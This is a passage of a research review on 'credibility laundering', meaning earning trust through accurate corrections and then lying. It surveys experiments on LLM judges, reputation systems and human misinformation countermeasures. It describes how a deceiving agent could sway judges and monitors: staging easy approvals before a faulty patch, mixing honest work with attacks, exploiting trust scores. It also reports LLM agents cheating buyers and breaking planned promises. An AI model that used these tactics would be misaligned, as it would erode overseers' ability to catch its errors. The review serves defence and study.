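Developers therefore face a tradeoff in deciding whether a model should learn from sources' track records. Doing so lets the model reject bad sources, but a source that has been good until now can exploit it. If the model ignores track records, a good one can't win it over, but it may follow a dog, a source that is never right, or an analyst with impossible figures.

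In Zhou and colleagues' results, profiles raised Gemini's score by about 12 points over having no history when the reliable peer stayed right, and lowered it by about 38 when that peer gave wrong answers. On average, the profiles therefore helped unless the best peer was wrong on more than about a quarter of the questions, which would be rare for an honest peer.

This average weights every question equally. A deceiver who followed Axelrod's threshold rule would save the lie for a question that mattered far more than the rest, such as whether it is safe to apply a patch that gives a coding model access to a company's servers.

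GPT-5-mini partly avoided this problem. When it could read its peers' reasoning and had named the most reliable one, its accuracy rose from 84.4% without history to 90.0% with a profile, and fell only to 83.3% when that peer became unreliable. It apparently used the record as a guide but still noticed bad arguments. The test had only 90 questions, so the model got five more right than without history in the first case and one fewer in the second, and the result needs repeating on a larger test. Such a model would be most exposed when it can't check the arguments for a claim, which is also when it most needs a source's record.

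## Experiments on language models: what earlier material does to a judge

There appears to be no published experiment in which an LLM judge reads several true corrections from one source and then rules on a false claim from the same source. The test would be simple to set up. For example, one judge could assess a coding model's faulty patch after seeing the model flag real bugs in other people's code, and another could assess the patch alone. For now, the evidence about judges comes from experiments on parts of this sequence.

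The closest results come from models that act or answer questions, rather than judge whether a claim or a piece of work is sound. In *The Long Con on the Web*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2026) found that coding agents were more likely to comply with a source's harmful request if the source had first given them accurate help. One agent complied in 86% of scenarios, compared with 25% without that help, and another in 68%, compared with 37.5%. Zhou and colleagues tested models that answered questions with a peer that was right at first and then wrong.

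*Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (2026), a study of 40 models and the deception game Werewolf, reports that models uncritically believe speakers they trust. It mentions that someone could exploit this weakness by winning an agent's trust and then feeding it misleading content.

### Checking a trusted partner less

An overseer who trusts a source may stop checking its work, and then a deceiver hardly needs to be convincing. Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, measured this with a cooperative game in which four agents each knew one part of a password. An agent could pay a coin to work out another part for itself, and it died if it submitted a wrong password. Three agents ran the model under test, and Chen scripted the fourth to be right or wrong.

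When the fourth agent was right in every game, four of the six models made 60% to 85% fewer checks than copies of themselves that remembered nothing of earlier games. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 4.9 checks per game to 1.3, and GPT-5.1 from 2.8 to 0.4. Two smaller models changed little. The counts include checks on every teammate, so part of the fall may come from growing trust in the whole team.

Even a partner that had failed could regain trust. When the scripted agent was wrong in the first game and right in the next ten, Opus made 2.1 checks per game in those ten, less than half as many as with no history. Gemini 3.1 Pro, however, checked as often as it did with no history. The game therefore supports the first two steps of credibility laundering, in which a good record earns trust and that trust extends to new answers, although the record here consisted of correct answers rather than corrections.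 Chen's scripted agent also failed on a fixed schedule, which a deceiver would not do.

In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), a simulated customer that began with more trust in an agent was less likely to detect the agent's lie, but also lost more trust by the end. The researchers set the starting level of trust, so the agent had not earned it.

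Newer models may instead check too often. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) wrote 324 scenarios in which a model decides three times whether to rely on, check or help an imperfect partner, and calculated the best choice for each decision. GPT-5.6 Sol made all three choices correctly in 97% of scenarios, and the other six models did so in 57% to 82%. Unnecessary checking was a common mistake. Claude Sonnet 5 bought a test in 29 of the 32 scenarios where it cost more than it was worth.

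A deceiver would find such a model harder to exploit. But the benchmark's scenarios state how each partner behaves and how its reliability may change. Outside the benchmark, an overseer has to guess both.

### A judge's own earlier verdicts

Developers often have a judge rule on many items in one conversation, because that costs less than starting a new conversation for each. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested whether earlier verdicts affect later ones. Twelve models answered yes-or-no questions about whether code was ready for production, whether a comment was appropriate and whether a meal was healthy. They judged each of 63 test items alone and after a history of 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier items with their verdicts. The verdicts were 90% "no" in some histories, 90% "yes" in others, and evenly split in the rest.

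Across about 84,000 responses, the average shift was about five percentage points, and a model's most common answer to an item changed in 15% of comparisons. The shift was 13.5 points on the items where a model's answers had varied most when it judged each item alone, and 4.1 points on those where it had always given the same answer. Fifty earlier verdicts had no more effect than five. For the same item, earlier verdicts that were mostly "no" moved the verdict about one and a half times as far as earlier verdicts that were mostly "yes".

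The direction in which the verdicts moved is less clear. Temkit writes that a history of rejections makes a judge more likely to reject. But the paper's formula subtracts the rate of "no" without a history from the rate with one, and the result for these histories is negative, which means rejections became less common.

| Earlier verdicts | Average shift | Direction in Temkit's description | Direction by the formula |
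|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly "no" | 11 points | Towards "no" | Towards "yes" |
| Evenly split | 10 points | Towards "no" | Towards "yes" |
| Mostly "yes" | 5 points | Towards "yes" | Towards "yes" |

Other results in the paper fit the formula better. When GPT-4.1 Nano judged code without a history, it gave "yes" a probability of 13%. Both kinds of lopsided history raised that probability, and the same happened with Llama 3.2 3B. In five printed examples, GPT-4.1 Nano rejected a comment all ten times when it saw only the comment, and approved it all ten times after a history of mostly rejections. If the formula is right, all three kinds of history made judges more lenient, by about nine points on average. The headline figure is lower because shifts towards "yes" count as negative in two rows of the table and positive in the third.

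The two readings agree for a run of easy approvals. If a coding model submits several simple, correct patches before a faulty one, the judge would probably be about five percentage points more likely to approve a typical item. An obviously bad patch would gain almost nothing, because earlier approvals hardly changed the verdicts on clearly bad items.

The formula and Temkit's description disagree about a coding model that first shows the judge other people's bugs. The judge would then have a history of rejections, which would make it about 11 points more lenient towards the model's own patch according to the formula, but stricter according to Temkit's description. So a staged correction might help or hurt the deceiver even before the judge has formed any opinion of the source.

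The judge in Temkit's experiment could not have formed such an opinion, because the earlier items did not come from a common source. The experiment shows that earlier items can change the verdict on later ones, which is part of the tactic's fourth step, but the judge was responding to its own record and not to anybody else's. To separate the effect of the judge's record from that of trust in the source, researchers could show two judges the same five approved patches, crediting them all to one author for the first judge and to five authors for the second. If the first judge was no more lenient than the second towards that author's next patch, trust in the source would have added nothing.

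The effect did not differ between five verdicts and fifty, which also suggests that something other than trust caused it. If each verdict were as strong evidence of honesty as one of the health account's refutations, with a likelihood ratio of 1.056, five would multiply the odds of honesty by 1.3 and fifty by about 15. Temkit did not test histories shorter than five verdicts, so the effect may begin with a single one.

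Two follow-up tests on GPT-4.1 Nano and Llama 3.2 3B help to explain the effect. When Temkit replaced fifty evenly split verdicts with fifty factual questions and answers, the shift on code fell from 30 points to 5 in the first model and from 45 to 18 in the second, so earlier judging mattered much more than earlier conversation. In the other test, five lopsided verdicts had the same effect whether they came at the start, came at the end or were scattered through a conversation of fifty. But their position could hardly have mattered, because the other 45 verdicts were evenly split, and evenly split histories alone had shifted these models about as much.

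The twelve models included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, and stronger models have since appeared. Among models from the same company, larger ones usually shifted less, although Gemini 2.5 Pro seemed to shift more than the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash.

### Scores left by an earlier judge

When a system sends rejected work back for revision, the next judge often also sees the earlier judge's score. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested whether such scores act as anchors, pulling new scores towards them. Eight models scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, where 4 was good enough to accept. In one condition, a judge saw only the task, the text and the scoring guide. In another, it was also told that the text was a revision, which attempt it was, and what score it had received before. The researchers had chosen that score at random from below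 4.

In 192,000 attempted evaluations, seven of the eight judges gave lower scores when they saw this record. Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores fell by 0.71 points on average, and its acceptance rate fell by 22 percentage points. GPT-4.1's scores fell by 0.41 points and its acceptance rate by 14 percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B showed no clear change.

The judges may have been reasonable. A low score from an earlier judge is normally some evidence that a text is weak, and nobody had told them these scores were random.

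A deceiver would instead want a good score to raise the next one. Kapetanovic and colleagues tested only low scores, and their results are mixed evidence about high ones. On one creative writing task, the average score GPT-4.1 gave fell from 5.0 to about 4.4, and the drop was almost the same whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. The judge may have reacted only to a sign that the work had failed before. On a summary, however, GPT-4.1's new score rose by about 0.27 for each extra point in the old one. If that continued above 4, a high score from one judge would raise the score from the next.

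The researchers also used 441 messages from a company's compliance system. People had sorted the messages into compliant, drifting and prohibited. An older model had misclassified 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these errors when it saw only the messages, and 11.3% when it also saw the older model's wrong labels. The older model had classified the other 219 correctly, so the researchers made up a wrong label for each, and GPT-4.1's accuracy on them fell from 76% to 68%.

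Some of the invented labels called a rule-breaking message compliant. A deceiver wants this kind of error, but the results do not separate it from the opposite error. Telling the model to disregard earlier verdicts prevented the loss of accuracy on these messages, but it did not help when GPT-4.1 scored the summary.

These experiments, like Temkit's, show that earlier material changes a later verdict. But the score was for an earlier version of the same work, so the judge did not have to extend trust to anything new. An agent's reputation score would be different because it rates the source and carries over from one piece of work to the next.

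### Answers that come with an explanation

A judge can be swayed even without any history. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models that can read images. Each judge saw an image, a question about it and a proposed answer, and had to say whether the answer was right. The questions concerned medical images, charts and pictures that often lead models to report things that aren't there. In the main test, 96 of the 180 answers were wrong. The researchers kept each answer the same and added different explanations, all written by GPT-5.4 mini.

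Without an explanation, the judges rejected 42.4% of the wrong answers on average. A plain justification lowered this rate by 12.7 points, and the kind of step-by-step reasoning that models produce as they work lowered it by 13.8. Arguments built on 41 persuasion techniques lowered it no more than the plain justification did. The table shows results for some of the judges.

| Judge | Wrong answers rejected, no explanation | With a plain justification | With step-by-step reasoning |
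|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.5% | 67.7% | 63.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 28.1% | 38.5% | 34.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 40.6% | 33.0% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.4% | 27.1% | 27.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 40.6% | 17.7% | 12.5% |
| Average of all 14 | 42.4% | 29.7% | 28.6% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna were the only judges that rejected more wrong answers when they read explanations, though Luna became more accepting on a separate set of questions. The eight open models lost about 20 points on average. Stronger models have since appeared, and the two exceptions suggest that some of them may be harder to mislead.

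The content of the explanation mattered, since empty text formatted like an explanation made judges slightly stricter, and an explanation taken from another question made them much stricter. Even when a judge had called an answer definitely incorrect, it accepted the same answer more than a third of the time after seeing a plausible explanation, compared with 10% after seeing empty text.

Judges also rejected fewer of the right answers, 12.6% with a plain justification compared with 23.3% without one. On average, they lowered their standard for accepting an answer without becoming clearly better or worse at telling right from wrong. This kind of change is easy to miss. Suppose a judge with these average rates checks 1,000 answers, of which 900 are right. Adding plain justifications raises the share of correct verdicts from 73% to 82%, because the judge accepts more right answers. The judge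 also accepts 70 of the 100 wrong answers, up from 58.

Staged corrections could likewise make a judge more willing to accept everything a source says, true or false. If most of the source's claims were true, a developer who tracked only the judge's overall accuracy might then see an improvement. An experiment on the tactic would therefore have to count accepted falsehoods separately.

Cai and colleagues' judges accepted false answers from a source with no track record, so the results concern only the third step of the tactic, the claim itself. Like the chatbots that argued for conspiracy theories, a deceiver may not need to earn trust first. Pradhan and Goley similarly found that impossible statistics received credit because the method looked careful.

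### Several rounds of persuasion

A source can also keep arguing. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, asked six models 1,236 yes-or-no questions on general knowledge, medicine and hate speech, then sent each model up to four messages supporting the wrong answer. After every message, they asked a separate question to check what the model now believed.

Over the four messages, GPT-4o-mini went from a right answer to a wrong one on 16% of the general knowledge questions and 57% of the medical ones. Llama 3.2 3B did so on more than 95% of both, usually after the first message. On average, models were least resistant on medical questions, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use one to check a health account. Larger models were not reliably more resistant, since Qwen 2.5 72B resisted less often than the 7B version on medicine and hate speech. Asking models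 to state their confidence made them give in sooner.

Claims about who was speaking had no consistent effect. When the messages appeared to come from someone with authority, Llama 3.3 70B gave up more of its correct general-knowledge answers, but Mistral 7B gave up fewer.

The persuader argued for falsehoods from the start and never built a record of accuracy, so the experiment roughly matches the comparison group that sees only the payload claim. A good record could have added almost nothing with Llama 3.2 3B, but GPT-4o-mini's general knowledge leaves more room for an effect, and a stronger judge might leave even more. All six models are old by the standards of late 2026, so their error rates are weak evidence about current judges.

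### An apology that changes nothing

No experiment seems to have tested how an LLM judge treats a source that corrects its own error. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) came closest in *Safer or Luckier?*, which studied judges that choose the safer of two responses. They added an apology to the start of a response and left the rest unchanged, so a harmful response stayed just as harmful.

In one test, each judge compared a response with the same response plus an apology, so the correct verdict was always a tie. The other, more realistic test paired responses from different models and measured how much a model's share of wins changed when its responses began with an apology. In the table, a positive number means the apology helped.

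| Judge | Preference for the apologetic copy, in points | Change in share of wins, in points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 97 | 15 |
| GPT-4o | 83 | 13 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 67 | 10 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 46 | 4 |
| Command R Plus | −2 | 1 |
| Command R | −49 | −8 |

Nine of the 11 judges preferred the apologetic copy, most of them strongly. The effect was much smaller when the responses also differed in other ways, but a 15-point shift could still change which of two models looked safer. In both tests, an apology made Command R less likely to prefer a response. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and much stronger ones have replaced them.

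Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant chose the apology because models often apologise when they refuse a dangerous request. In ordinary data, a judge that treats an apology as a sign of safety will therefore usually be right, but the judge fails when someone adds the apology on purpose. A judge that agreed with human raters could still fail this way, because it could have been relying on the apology when it agreed with them on ordinary responses.

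The result only loosely supports the tactic's first step. The apology admitted no mistake and corrected nothing, and the judge was given no other claim from the same source. The apology improved the verdict on the text it was attached to, whereas a deceiver who plants an error and then corrects it wants to make a later falsehood more believable.

Other signs of reliability did not work as well. When Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant added an invented reference to an authoritative source, most judges rated the response less safe or about the same. In the comparison of near-identical copies, Command R penalized the false reference almost as much as the apology. A deceiver would therefore have to find out which shows of good conduct a particular model rewards.

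## Simulations: AI agents that earn and spend a reputation

In most of the experiments on people and models, the researchers decided when a reliable source would start to lie. These experiments measure how a receiver reacts, but not whether a deceiver would think of waiting to lie. Ettinger and Jehiel's game was an exception because it let people choose when to lie. Simulations can give language models the same choice.

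### A market where sellers can cheat

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) simulated an online market with ten sellers and ten buyers. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, played all of them. The researchers ran the market five times, for ten rounds each.

Sellers made goods of high or low quality and could advertise either kind as the other. Goods advertised as high quality sold for a fixed price of $8, and the rest sold for $3. Buyers learned the real quality after paying, then gave the seller a thumbs up or a thumbs down. The totals were public.

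| Real quality | Advertised quality | Seller's profit | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | $4 | $4 |
| Low | Low | $1 | $1 |
| Low | High | $6 | −$4 |
| High | Low | −$1 | $9 |

In every round, the researchers also interviewed each seller about five known weaknesses of reputation systems. The sellers kept no memory of these interviews.

| Weakness | How a seller exploits it | Answers showing intent |
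|---|---|---|
| Exit | Cheats in the last round, when a reputation has no further use | 100% |
| Re-entry | Abandons a bad record and returns under a new identity | 63% |
| Initial window | Cheats before buyers have any ratings to go by | 43% |
| Value imbalance | Builds a record on low-stakes sales, then cheats on high-stakes ones | 23% |
| Reputation lag | Cheats while the latest bad ratings are still invisible | 16% |

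Exit is the simplest form of what Sobel calls cashing in on a reputation. Value imbalance is the closest to credibility laundering, because the seller chooses easy occasions to be honest.

### Cheap goods and dear ones

A seller can exploit value imbalance because ratings don't reflect the value of a sale. In this market, a thumbs up for a $3 sale looked the same as one for an $8 sale. A seller could spend $18 per round on production, enough for nine low-quality goods or four high-quality ones. Honestly selling the low-quality goods would earn $7 less profit ($9 instead of $16) but more than twice as many good ratings (nine instead of four).

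The health account does the same when it refutes the onion cure, if followers judge it only by how often it was right. The comparison is imperfect because the buyer of an honest $3 product gains a dollar, while followers who already rejected the onion cure gain nothing.

However, the interview question asked about a different strategy, in which sellers cut their prices sharply to gain a high reputation quickly, "potentially to leverage it later". Sellers in this market couldn't set prices. The 23% is therefore the share of answers in favour of such price cuts, and some of those sellers may not have intended to cheat afterwards, since a shop can offer opening discounts without planning a fraud. Lei and colleagues don't report how often a seller was honest about cheap goods and then cheated on expensive ones.

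They suggest that a seller could build a reputation by selling high-quality goods as low quality, at a loss of $1 each. But with only two possible ratings, selling low-quality goods honestly should earn the same thumbs up at a profit.

### What sellers said and what they did

The sellers behaved much more honestly than their answers suggested. For the exit question, they had to imagine that the current round was the last and that the market would then delete their reputations. All of them said they would switch to low quality.

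If they had done so in the real last round, they could have made 90 low-quality goods between them. In the market without extra safeguards, sellers made an average of only 10 to 13 low-quality goods in every round after the first, including those they labelled honestly. They also made at least 13 high-quality goods per round, which takes three or four sellers. Among sellers who passed off low-quality goods as high quality, written reasoning about deception did become more common in rounds eight to ten.

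Sellers also said they would re-enter under a new identity far more often than they did, choosing it in 63% of their answers but only about 11 times per 100 decisions. The question partly explains this gap, because sellers had to suppose that they already had many bad reviews for fraud.

In one set of results, 26% of all the goods that sellers listed were low-quality goods advertised as high quality. In another set, 46 of the 357 goods sold, or 13%, were misrepresented this way. Lei and colleagues do not explain the difference.

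A seller who fully understood the market would have cheated every time. Buyers had enough money to buy everything on offer, and they did, so ratings affected neither sales nor prices. Cheating on nine goods per round would have earned $54, compared with $16 for four honest high-quality sales. But sellers had read in their instructions that a better rating might attract more buyers, so they had reason to protect reputations that earned them nothing. This makes the market a poor test of whether building a reputation is profitable.

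The instructions also told each seller that its sole objective was profit and that it could advertise any quality it liked, and they stated how much it would earn by cheating. The results therefore show that the model would take an opportunity the designers had pointed out, but not how often a deployed sales agent would look for one.

Changing the payoffs also changed the result. When sellers could back a claim with a deposit of up to $8, which a cheated buyer could collect for a $1 fee, the number of fake high-quality goods fell from 46 to 14 per run.

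The exit problem also occurs outside simulations. Lei and colleagues cite research by the economists Luís Cabral and Ali Hortaçsu, who found that negative feedback about eBay sellers rose by 44% before the sellers left the site.

### Do agents wait before they deceive?

When researchers let newer models choose, the models did not usually start out honest and become dishonest later. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents play six games for ten rounds. In each round, an agent wrote a private plan, announced what it would do and then acted. The private plans let the researchers distinguish promises an agent had planned to break from those it decided to break later.

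Broken promises became more common over time in only one of the 18 combinations of model and game where all five agents ran on the same model. In that one, a game where somebody has to volunteer to take a loss, GPT-5.2 broke 10% of its promises in the first round and at least a third by the fifth. More often, agents broke promises at first and then largely stopped. In a game about splitting a restaurant bill, Claude Opus 4.6 broke all its promises in the first round and 6% in the second.

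Many of the lies were planned. In the games with the most broken promises, more than 90% of the broken promises matched the agent's private plan. But those plans covered a single round, so they aren't evidence that an agent was building trust to exploit later. Some broken promises were harmless. Llama 4 Maverick kept announcing that it would order an expensive meal and then ordered a cheap one, which left the whole table better off.

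Every round of these games had the same stakes, so a deceiver had little reason to start honestly and save a lie for later. Honest starts might therefore have been rare more because of the games' design than because of the models' own tendencies.

### A good record at the wrong skill

A deceiver can also build a record on one kind of task and exploit it on another. *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?* (Xia and Wang, 2026) studies systems that send each task to the agent with the best record at the relevant skill. Such a system often has few results for a skill, so it also uses results from related skills. For example, an agent that handles one payment app well will probably do well with another.

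Suppose the system counts results from a related skill at a tenth of their normal weight. An honest agent has completed 90 of 100 tasks in the skill that matters and has no other record, so it scores 0.9. An attacker has never tried that skill but has completed one easy task in a related skill. Its score is a weighted average of that single success:

(0.1 × 1) / 0.1 = 1

The attacker gets the job. Reducing the weight to a hundredth would not help, because the weight appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels out.

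Xia and Wang measured the loss from sending tasks to the wrong agent, where 0 means the system always chose the best one. Adding an attacker of this kind raised the loss from 0 to 0.94. The attacker's record was genuine, so checking whether it had completed the easy task would not have exposed it. Forbidding the system to borrow evidence for agents with no direct results limits the attack, but an attacker can get around this rule by completing some tasks in the target skill.

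The health account's followers make the same mistake as this system when they trust the account on blood pressure because of its record on sham cures. Most of the models in Guan's village experiment made it too. But Xia and Wang's attacker was part of a calculation, so no language model had to think of the strategy.

### How an average lets a late lie through

Even when all the tasks are of one kind, an average over past answers falls slowly after a reliable source starts giving false ones. Beta reputation, a common score, adds one to the number of correct answers and divides the result by the total number of answers plus two. An agent that has been right 30 times out of 30 scores 31/32, or about 97%.

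Suppose a system accepts answers without checking from any agent that scores above 90%. The agent lies on its thirty-first answer. The system accepts the lie, later learns that it was false, and lowers the score to 31/33, or 94%. The agent is still above 90%, so the system accepts a second lie, and then a third. The score falls below the threshold, to 89%, only after the third lie.

A score that gives more weight to recent answers changes faster. The table includes one that starts at 50% and, after each answer, adds 85% of the old score to 15% of the new result.

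| Correct answers before the first lie | Beta score before the first lie | Lies accepted under the Beta score | Lies accepted under the recent-answer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 92% | 1 | 1 |
| 30 | 97% | 3 | 1 |
| 100 | 99% | 11 | 1 |

Neither score can stop the first lie, because the system updates them only after accepting an answer. The recent-answer score also recovers quickly. After 30 correct answers and one lie, three more correct answers bring it back above 90%.

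Both scores give easy and hard questions the same weight. An honest agent that took on harder questions and got 24 out of 30 right would have a Beta score of 78%, and the system would never accept its answers without checking them.

### Judging the current answer too

*MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares both scores, among other methods, with its own. It studies multi-agent debate, in which several models answer the same question, may revise their answers after reading one another's, and then combine them. In a reputation system, agents that did well on past questions get more weight in the final vote. Like the peer profiles in *Epistemic Context Learning*, these weights describe only past performance.

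MiniRep therefore also rates each new answer before counting it. The rating depends on how well the answer agrees with the others, a small language model's estimate of how likely it is to be correct, and whether it shows signs of manipulation. A poor rating lowers the agent's weight immediately, however good its record. MiniRep's record of the agent's recent quality also falls almost four times as fast after a poor answer as it rises after a good one.

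The researchers tested groups of ten agents, three of them dishonest, on seven kinds of attack. In three, the dishonest agents worked together to promote a wrong conclusion. In two others, they made small changes to honest answers, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus. In the remaining two, they answered the first 30 of 100 tasks honestly, then either all three attacked on every later task or only some attacked at a time.

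The table shows how many of 100 programming tasks each method got right when the dishonest agents ran on strong models and all attacked from task 31 onwards.

| Method | No attack | Agents turn after 30 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Equal votes | 83 | 45 |
| TrueSkill, a rating system from online games | 77 | 51 |
| Beta reputation | 79 | 75 |
| Recent-answer score | 79 | 77 |
| MiniRep | 79 | 81 |

MiniRep performed best, though the two simple scores did nearly as well. They had 70 tasks to detect agents that lied every time, and each task counted equally. A single well-timed lie would have come when the simple scores rated the agent most trustworthy. The results do not show how often each method accepted an agent's first lie.

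In eight tests with agents that turned malicious, MiniRep beat every other method in five and tied for first in two. Its clearest advantage was on mathematics problems, where it averaged 62% across all kinds of attack, compared with 54% for the best alternative. The advantage disappeared with a group of weaker models.

MiniRep was much worse at recognising dishonest answers than at limiting their influence. For the kinds of attack used in its training, its detector flagged only 35% of dishonest answers in mathematics and 9% in programming. It probably succeeded more by rating the quality of answers than by detecting dishonesty. Rating quality would help less with a payload claim that neither the other agents nor the small model could judge.

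The researchers also simplified the problem by replaying stored answers without any rounds of debate, and MiniRep had information about which agents ran on the same underlying model. The researchers fixed the turning point, so this test does not show when a dishonest agent would choose to turn.

A deceiver might last longer by staying partly honest. In a simulation of another reputation system, *DART* (2026), attacks began around round 30. The system removed one attacker by round 32, but two others that mixed attacks with honest work lasted until rounds 41 and 50.

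### Penalties when nobody knows the truth

All these scores depend on somebody eventually learning which answers were false. Online marketplaces often can't learn this, because the seller knows more about a product than anyone else. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulated a marketplace that receives only complaints. Some misled buyers never complain, and some satisfied buyers complain by mistake.

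The researchers assumed that buyers examine a trusted seller's claims less closely, so the same lie draws fewer complaints as the seller's reputation rises. With their figures, a lie by a seller with no reputation was 4.6 times as likely to draw a complaint as one by a seller with a perfect reputation. Beta reputation adds to the problem because a long clean record dilutes the few complaints that do arrive. The health account would have both advantages, since its followers are loyal and its record is clean.

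Yang and colleagues' remedy makes the penalty grow with reputation:

penalty = *c* × (1 + 3.6 × reputation) × (complaint rate − allowance)

Here *c* sets the overall severity, reputation runs from 0 to 1, and the allowance covers mistaken complaints. Sellers are penalized only when complaints exceed the allowance. Above it, the penalty for a given complaint rate is 4.6 times as large for the most trusted seller as for a seller with no reputation, which offsets the lack of scrutiny that trusted sellers receive. Honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule, compared with 96% under Beta reputation. But the 4.6 depends on an assumption about how trust affects complaints, and a real marketplace would have to measure that effect.

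With the penalty alone, the four language models that played sellers kept inventing product features at almost the same rate, even as their reputations and sales fell. Explaining in the instructions that lies would reduce their sales made them write more about correcting themselves, but about half of the features they added were still false. Showing them a short note after their score had fallen, to prompt them to reconsider what they had done, reduced the share of false features much more, to between 6% and 31%, depending on the model.

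These sellers were also bad at exploiting the rule when told to. A perfectly calculating seller would lie just enough to keep complaints within the allowance, misleading about 2% of buyers. When instructed to do this, the models misled 24% to 35% of buyers and ruined their own reputations. All four models date from 2025 or earlier, and stronger ones may judge the limit better.

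## Trials of countermeasures

Even a robust reputation score changes only after a source has told its first lie. To avoid believing that lie, a reader or judge can look into the source, learn to expect the trick, check the claims that matter most, or ignore who made them. Researchers have tested versions of most of these methods, but mainly against ordinary misinformation from sources that had done nothing to earn trust.

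### Looking up the source

Professional fact-checkers often leave an unfamiliar website to see what others say about it, a habit known as lateral reading. A follower who did this with the health account might learn that its owner sells the extract. But an account that has published only accurate corrections has given people little reason to complain, so the search might turn up only praise. Checking the account's earlier posts and finding them accurate could make matters worse, as feedback did in Jones and colleagues' quiz.

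*Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions*, a randomised trial with 2,666 German adults, compared a lesson in lateral reading with one in searching for evidence about the claim itself. Both lessons made people slightly better at telling good information from bad, though some of the gains could have been due to chance. Two weeks later, the groups no longer clearly differed. Lateral reading lowered trust in untrustworthy sources, while searching for the claim raised trust in trustworthy ones.

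Searching for the claim should work better against staged corrections than checking the account that makes it. The account's record is clean, but the extract is useless whoever recommends it, and a search for its name might find a doctor's warning. This is an inference, because the German trial dealt with news outlets and claims in general, not with a source that had been accurate in order to lie later.

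Getting people to search at all is difficult. In *The impact of interventions against science disinformation in high school students*, Martini, Floris and colleagues randomly assigned 100 Italian school classes to watch one of three videos or none. One video, about 20 minutes long, demonstrated lateral reading. The 2,288 students then judged whether Instagram posts from mostly unfamiliar sources were scientifically valid. None of the videos measurably improved their accuracy overall. Students who said they had looked elsewhere for information did better, but they were too few to raise the average, and they may have been more careful to begin with.

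Practice may help more than a single video. *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* describes a trial across an urban school district in which students practised lateral reading in class and became significantly better at judging credibility. Motivation also matters. In *Lateral reading and monetary incentives to spot disinformation about science*, paying people for accurate answers helped even when the posts drew on technical reports.

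### Warning people about the trick

Inoculation means showing people a weakened example of a manipulation technique, and explaining how it works, before they encounter a real one. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. Both games and videos made people better at telling reliable from unreliable news. An earlier review of 42 studies, *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, found that inoculation made misinformation seem less credible by 0.36 standard deviations and real information more credible by 0.20.

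Researchers often test people straight after a lesson, on examples written to match it. *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed* (Wang, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) reports four randomised experiments, with 3,832 people, in conditions closer to ordinary use. Participants scrolled through a simulated feed and, partway through, watched a 90-second video, either about emotional manipulation or on an unrelated topic. The manipulation video reduced sharing of manipulative posts only when the feed consisted entirely of artificial posts about that one technique. The benefit disappeared when the researchers added other kinds of manipulation or used real tweets.

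A staged correction would be harder to recognise than an emotional post. The Italian inoculation video taught students to spot emotive content, conspiracy theories, impersonation, attempts to discredit others and trolling. The health account's first three posts use none of these techniques. A useful warning would have to describe the whole sequence of posts, and followers could apply it only once the claim about the extract appeared.

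The best evidence that such a warning might work comes from Ettinger and Jehiel's game, in which receivers became more cautious after encountering the tactic. But losing points to a liar is more memorable than a warning, and telling receivers what the senders wanted did not protect them the first time.

### Discrediting the source afterwards

Once the payload claim is public, a critic can attack the claim, the source or both. *Don't believe them! Reducing misinformation influence through source discreditation* (Ecker, Prike and colleagues, 2024) compared these options. In the first experiment, 292 Americans each read five invented news articles. In one, a researcher said that a blood pressure drug also relieved menopause symptoms. In some versions a gynaecologist replied that this was false, in some she revealed that the drug's maker funded the researcher, and in some she did both.

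Participants then answered questions that measured how much they relied on the claim, such as whether health insurance should cover the drug for menopause. People who had never seen the false claim averaged 4.11 out of 10, so the last column of the table shows only reliance above that level.

| What followed the false claim | Reliance on the claim (of 10) | Share of the claim's effect removed |
|---|---|---|
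| Nothing | 6.87 | 0% |
| An attack on the source | 5.17 | 62% |
| A correction | 4.62 | 82% |
| Both | 4.17 | 98% |

Discrediting the source therefore worked alone, but less well than a correction, and the combination worked best.

The second experiment, with 564 people, bears more directly on credibility laundering because it also tested whether distrust of a source spreads to new claims, as a deceiver hopes trust will. Participants read that a source had a conflict of interest or a history of false claims, then rated how far they would believe other statements from it. Belief in new claims from a person fell from 5.86 to 4.60 after the conflict of interest and to 4.10 after the history of false claims. For a magazine, it fell from 5.89 to 4.70 and 4.63, respectively.

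A critic of the health account could not truthfully accuse it of a history of false claims, because it had none before the extract. Its conflict of interest would be a better target. Ecker and colleagues cite an experiment by Barnes and colleagues (2018) in which attacking a scientist's trustworthiness reduced belief in misleading claims as much as rebutting them did, while attacking the scientist's competence had no effect. An attack on trustworthiness suits a source that knows the truth and hides it. However, Ecker and colleagues also cite a study in which corrections worked equally well whether people learned that the original falsehood was deliberate or an honest mistake.

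Ecker and colleagues used fictional sources, so participants had no history with them. The same attack could have less effect on followers who have seen an account be right for a year, because they have some reason to doubt its critics.

### Fifty chosen claims or five random ones

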